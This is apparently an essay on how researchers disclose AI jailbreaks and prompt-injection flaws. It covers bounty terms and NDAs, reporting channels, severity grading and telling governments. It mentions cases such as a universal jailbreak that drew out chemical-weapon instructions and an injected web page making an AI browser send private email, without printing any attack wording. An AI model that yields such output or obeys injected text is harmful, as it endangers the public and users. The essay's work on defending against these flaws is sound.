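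Many AI flaws won't be fully patched, and for these the disclosure deadline matters less than whether users can protect themselves. If they can't, publishing the method in this example raises their losses from $10,000 to $200,000 a day indefinitely. But if a warning lets them cut their losses to $5,000 a day, the researcher should publish the warning immediately. Arora and colleagues likewise find that the deadline should be shorter when some users can work around a flaw, although those who can't may end up worse off.

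### What AI companies accept

A researcher can report a flaw to the developer only if someone there will accept the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies. About 40% paid for reports through a bug bounty programme, 16% had a formal policy but did not pay, and another 8% offered little more than an email address.

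The few policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities accepted some types more readily than others.

| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that companies care most about their own losses. Model extraction and prompt injection hurt the developer or its customers, while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people.

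The companies gave other reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that others could not reliably reproduce the problem. Google states in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be "completely infeasible". Google's first reason makes sense for a user who gets a chatbot to swear, but not for one who gets instructions for a weapon. Its second is better, because a bounty programme for ordinary software pays for flaws that engineers can remove one by one, whereas a company that pays for every jailbreak could keep paying for slight variations on the same one.

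According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also says that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers the reporting tools inside its products. They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone would respond. Google's argument against bounties doesn't justify the lack of a suitable channel, because the company could provide a form for the most dangerous jailbreaks without paying for them.

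The policies that Piao and colleagues studied date from August 2025 or earlier. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gave an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with partly redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

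Researchers may also fear that a company will take legal action or close their account, because looking for dangerous answers breaks most developers' rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws promise some legal protection to people who report in good faith, compared with 18% of the others. But that protection may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them.

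### Bounty terms and the case for secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, the finder may not be free to warn that company.

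Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy, because a published jailbreak for biological weapons could help a criminal before the company fixes it. Secrecy can make sense even after a fix, because an attacker might change the prompt to get past an incomplete fix, or try the original on a less protected model. These risks justify keeping prompts and dangerous answers private, but not hiding for years that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the company took to fix it.

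Companies also have less respectable reasons for not acknowledging a report. They like to advertise that outside testers failed to break their models, so a successful jailbreak is embarrassing. It may also create legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. There is no direct evidence that embarrassment or legal risk explains any particular silence, and a small or disorganized safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

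Restrictive terms can also lead more people to publish jailbreaks. Someone who won't sign an NDA, or whose application the company rejects, may post their jailbreak on social media. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

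Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their criteria for severity, and let an independent expert review disputed decisions. Both have a stake in these rules, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But their proposals would still allow secrecy for the strongest reason, which is to keep working jailbreaks from attackers.

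Anthropic already offers something close to this for one type of flaw. After the government forced Fable 5 offline, the company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish the findings at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has kept the stricter terms for biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Pressure probably explains the channel's timing, but there is also a reason to treat the two subjects differently. Defenders can quickly patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while there may be no equivalent defence against a new pathogen.

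### Telling several developers at once

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave most of the danger in place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields and classified flaws in different ways. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies usually had to contact each one separately.

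Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then built an open-source reporting form called FLARE-AI. Only six fields are mandatory, and later questions depend on earlier answers. A researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form also gives guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, because a researcher could break the law by attaching it as evidence.

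FLARE-AI makes reporting easier but can't make a company respond. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sends reports into the process CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. They want a similar independent organization for AI that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant officials at the same time, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Developers could no longer keep a flaw quiet indefinitely by refusing permission to publish.

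Telling more people also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the flaw is fixed, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one recipient and 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A researcher should therefore test which models have the flaw, then send the working method only to the developers of those models. Others can receive a general warning.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

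Developers, researchers and officials could agree more easily on a response if they measured severity in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It uses four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it gives attackers more than their existing tools do |
| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack |
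| Ease of weaponization | turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | attackers can easily obtain the technique |

Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is zero, they skip the other criteria and assign CJS-0.

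The fourth criterion makes severity depend partly on what the researcher does. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score if it is public. The same jailbreak can therefore move up a level when its finder publishes the method. This is a sensible way to measure the immediate danger, but it could let a developer blame the researcher for a weakness the developer created. A fair evaluation would score the flaw twice, once as reported and once as if the method were public.

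Under the capability criterion, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably count as CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic and its partners drafted the scale after a dispute over this question, so the company had an interest in the answer, but the criterion is reasonable.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a similar rating system, modeled on the established one for ordinary software flaws. If many companies adopt it, a researcher will be able to tell them all how serious a jailbreak is without learning each one's private criteria. People may still disagree about the score, and developers have a reason to give low scores as long as they grade reports about their own models.

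### Telling a government

Officials may be able to act when a developer refuses to. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research centre CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, grade its severity and decide when to allow public disclosure. Depending on the grade, the response could range from a simple fix to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model.

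Such a process would help researchers whom developers have ignored and make officials' reactions easier to predict. But officials could also use their control over disclosure to hide a flaw that embarrasses them or that an intelligence agency wants to exploit. A time limit like the one researchers give companies would reduce this risk.

Official reactions were hard to predict in the summer of 2026, when a narrow jailbreak took Fable 5 offline but universal ones did not stop the release of GPT-5.6. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, described the two cases as examples of the same pattern. They differed in other ways, but a researcher deciding whether to report a jailbreak could easily have concluded that the outcome of reporting one depended on luck or politics.

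In July 2026 one jailbreaker withheld a technique partly to avoid "more model bans". This is a single case, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Suppose a jailbreaker thinks losing the model would be ten times as bad as fixing a flaw would be good. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile only if the chance of a ban is below 10%. After Fable 5, a jailbreaker could plausibly have put the chance higher.

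If a researcher finds a jailbreak and stays silent, it can remain usable, and someone else may discover it. The researcher can report it privately to the developer, but the developer may pass it on. Anthropic, for example, has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. That promise gives officials better information about each reported jailbreak, but people may report fewer of them as a result.

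A severe reaction also changes who reports. People who like a model and want it repaired may stay silent, while competitors and people who want it banned have strong reasons to call officials. A larger share of reports would then come from people who gain from a shutdown. Officials could limit this effect by announcing in advance that they will respond to minor jailbreaks by asking the company for a repair, and by keeping to that policy even when they dislike the company.

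### Publishing in order to slow deployment

Some people may want to publish a flaw because they hope it will slow AI down. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe, so a delay would prevent more harm than it causes.
2. Publishing the flaw will reduce deployment.
3. Repairs and rivals will not cancel out the reduction.
4. The benefit of the delay is greater than the harm from anyone who misuses the published information.

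The first premise is more plausible for some systems than for others. It is weak, for example, for a robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers. A researcher therefore has to defend it for the particular product and can't rely only on a general belief that AI is moving too fast.

The second and third premises are the weakest, because a researcher has little control over what happens after publication. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a demonstration delays wide use of a product by 90 days and a 20% chance that it leads to a repair that brings wide use forward by 60 days. The expected delay is 0.1 × 90 − 0.2 × 60 = −3 days, so publication slightly speeds up deployment. If the chance of a repair is 10% instead, the expected delay is 3 days. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to know which case applies.

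The delay may also push users towards less careful developers. A developer that invites outsiders to test its models and publish the results will collect more public failures than one that ignores researchers. If users move to the second developer, they may end up with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoids part of this problem by testing four developers' models under identical conditions, so developers that cooperate with researchers don't look worse just because people know more about them.

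The fourth premise depends on what the researcher publishes. A complete attack method attracts the most attention and helps attackers the most, so someone who wants a big reaction has a reason to reveal more than is safe. People who never agreed to this strategy would bear its risk. With biological weapons, a single successful misuse could outweigh any plausible benefit from delaying one product by a few weeks.

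A researcher who publishes to influence deployment also risks losing credibility. Suppose half the flaws a researcher finds are severe, and the researcher labels 90% of the severe flaws and 10% of the minor ones as severe. Then 90% of the flaws labelled severe really are severe. If the researcher starts labelling 60% of the minor flaws as severe to slow deployment, that figure falls to 60%. Developers may stop giving the researcher early access to models, and officials may become more sceptical of other safety researchers too.

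Hoping that a finding will delay deployment doesn't make it false, and researchers need not hide that hope or be neutral about AI. The motive becomes a problem when it changes what or when they publish, for example by leading them to exaggerate a flaw, leave out results that make the product look good, or hold a finding until the day of a launch. Researchers who want slower deployment can also argue for it openly, or support a permit system that gives officials the power to act on evidence. Publishing a flaw and hoping that users, companies and governments all react in the right way is much less reliable.

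### Publishing because people are entitled to know

Another argument for publication applies whether it slows deployment or speeds it up. People who bear a risk are entitled to know about it so they can decide whether to accept it. Officials are entitled to know because they are responsible for protecting the public and can't do so if companies hide failures. The Australian government, for example, learned of the breach of its Medicare portal about three months late and could do nothing in the meantime.

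On this view, a researcher should publish even if the news increases deployment, for instance because the company repairs the flaw and gains customers. Those customers will have made their own informed choice. The researcher should also publish results that show a product to be safe, which someone trying to slow deployment would be tempted to leave out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two models had resisted its attacks and that two had not.

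People have a right to know about a danger, but that doesn't entitle them to instructions for causing it. A user of an AI browser needs to know that a web page can make it send private email, which settings reduce the risk, and whether the company has fixed the problem. Knowing the exact wording of the attack wouldn't help the user decide whether or how to use the browser. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that a tester can publish useful results without revealing that wording. It gives the share of attempts that break each model's safeguards. In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on misuse related to chemical weapons. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private mainly so that developers don't train on them, but this also keeps them from attackers.

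Outsiders can't fully check results when the test is private. A researcher can give the method to a few independent experts, who then confirm the finding publicly. That takes time and increases the risk of a leak, but it is better than asking everyone to trust a tester who may be selling security services.

Even a statement that a flaw exists can help attackers. They learn little from hearing that a chatbot has a universal jailbreak, because AISI has found one in every system it has tested, but knowing which model is easiest to break helps them choose where to start. Users and officials need the same information to choose or regulate a product, so a researcher can't keep it from attackers and still inform the public. A short delay while the developer repairs the worst weaknesses is reasonable, as long as the developer can't extend it indefinitely.

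The argument is more complicated for jailbreaks than for prompt injections, because most people at risk from a jailbreak don't use the product, so they can't protect themselves by switching to another. They depend on officials and developers to act for them. When researchers find a dangerous jailbreak, their duty to inform is therefore strongest toward officials. The public mainly needs to know how serious such flaws are and how quickly companies fix them.

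### Comparing the options

The best option depends on what the researcher is trying to achieve.

| Option | Repair | Informed users | Regulation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Strong pressure, but attackers can act first | Full information, including details most users don't need | Officials can check the claim | Possible, with the greatest risk of misuse |
| Publish the flaw but not the method | Good if the developer also gets the method | Good | Useful, though officials may want proof | Possible, with less risk of misuse |
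| Tell the developer first | Best in most cases | Good if publication follows | Later, if publication follows | Unlikely once the developer has a repair |
| Tell a government | Good if officials pass on the details | Poor unless officials publish | Best where officials have legal powers | Most direct, but hard to predict |
| Tell other developers | Best for a shared flaw | Poor | Little effect | Unlikely |
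| Stay silent | None | None | None | None |

For a dangerous jailbreak of a hosted model, a researcher can meet three of the four aims by sending the method to the affected developers, telling officials how serious the jailbreak is, and publishing a description without the prompts by a fixed date. If users can protect themselves from a prompt injection, researchers should warn them immediately, even before the flaw is fixed. If nobody can fix a flaw or guard against it, researchers should keep the working method private as long as attackers are unlikely to find it themselves.

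Researchers should decide what to disclose, to whom and when before signing anything. Those who join a bounty programme first may need the developer's permission to make their findings public.
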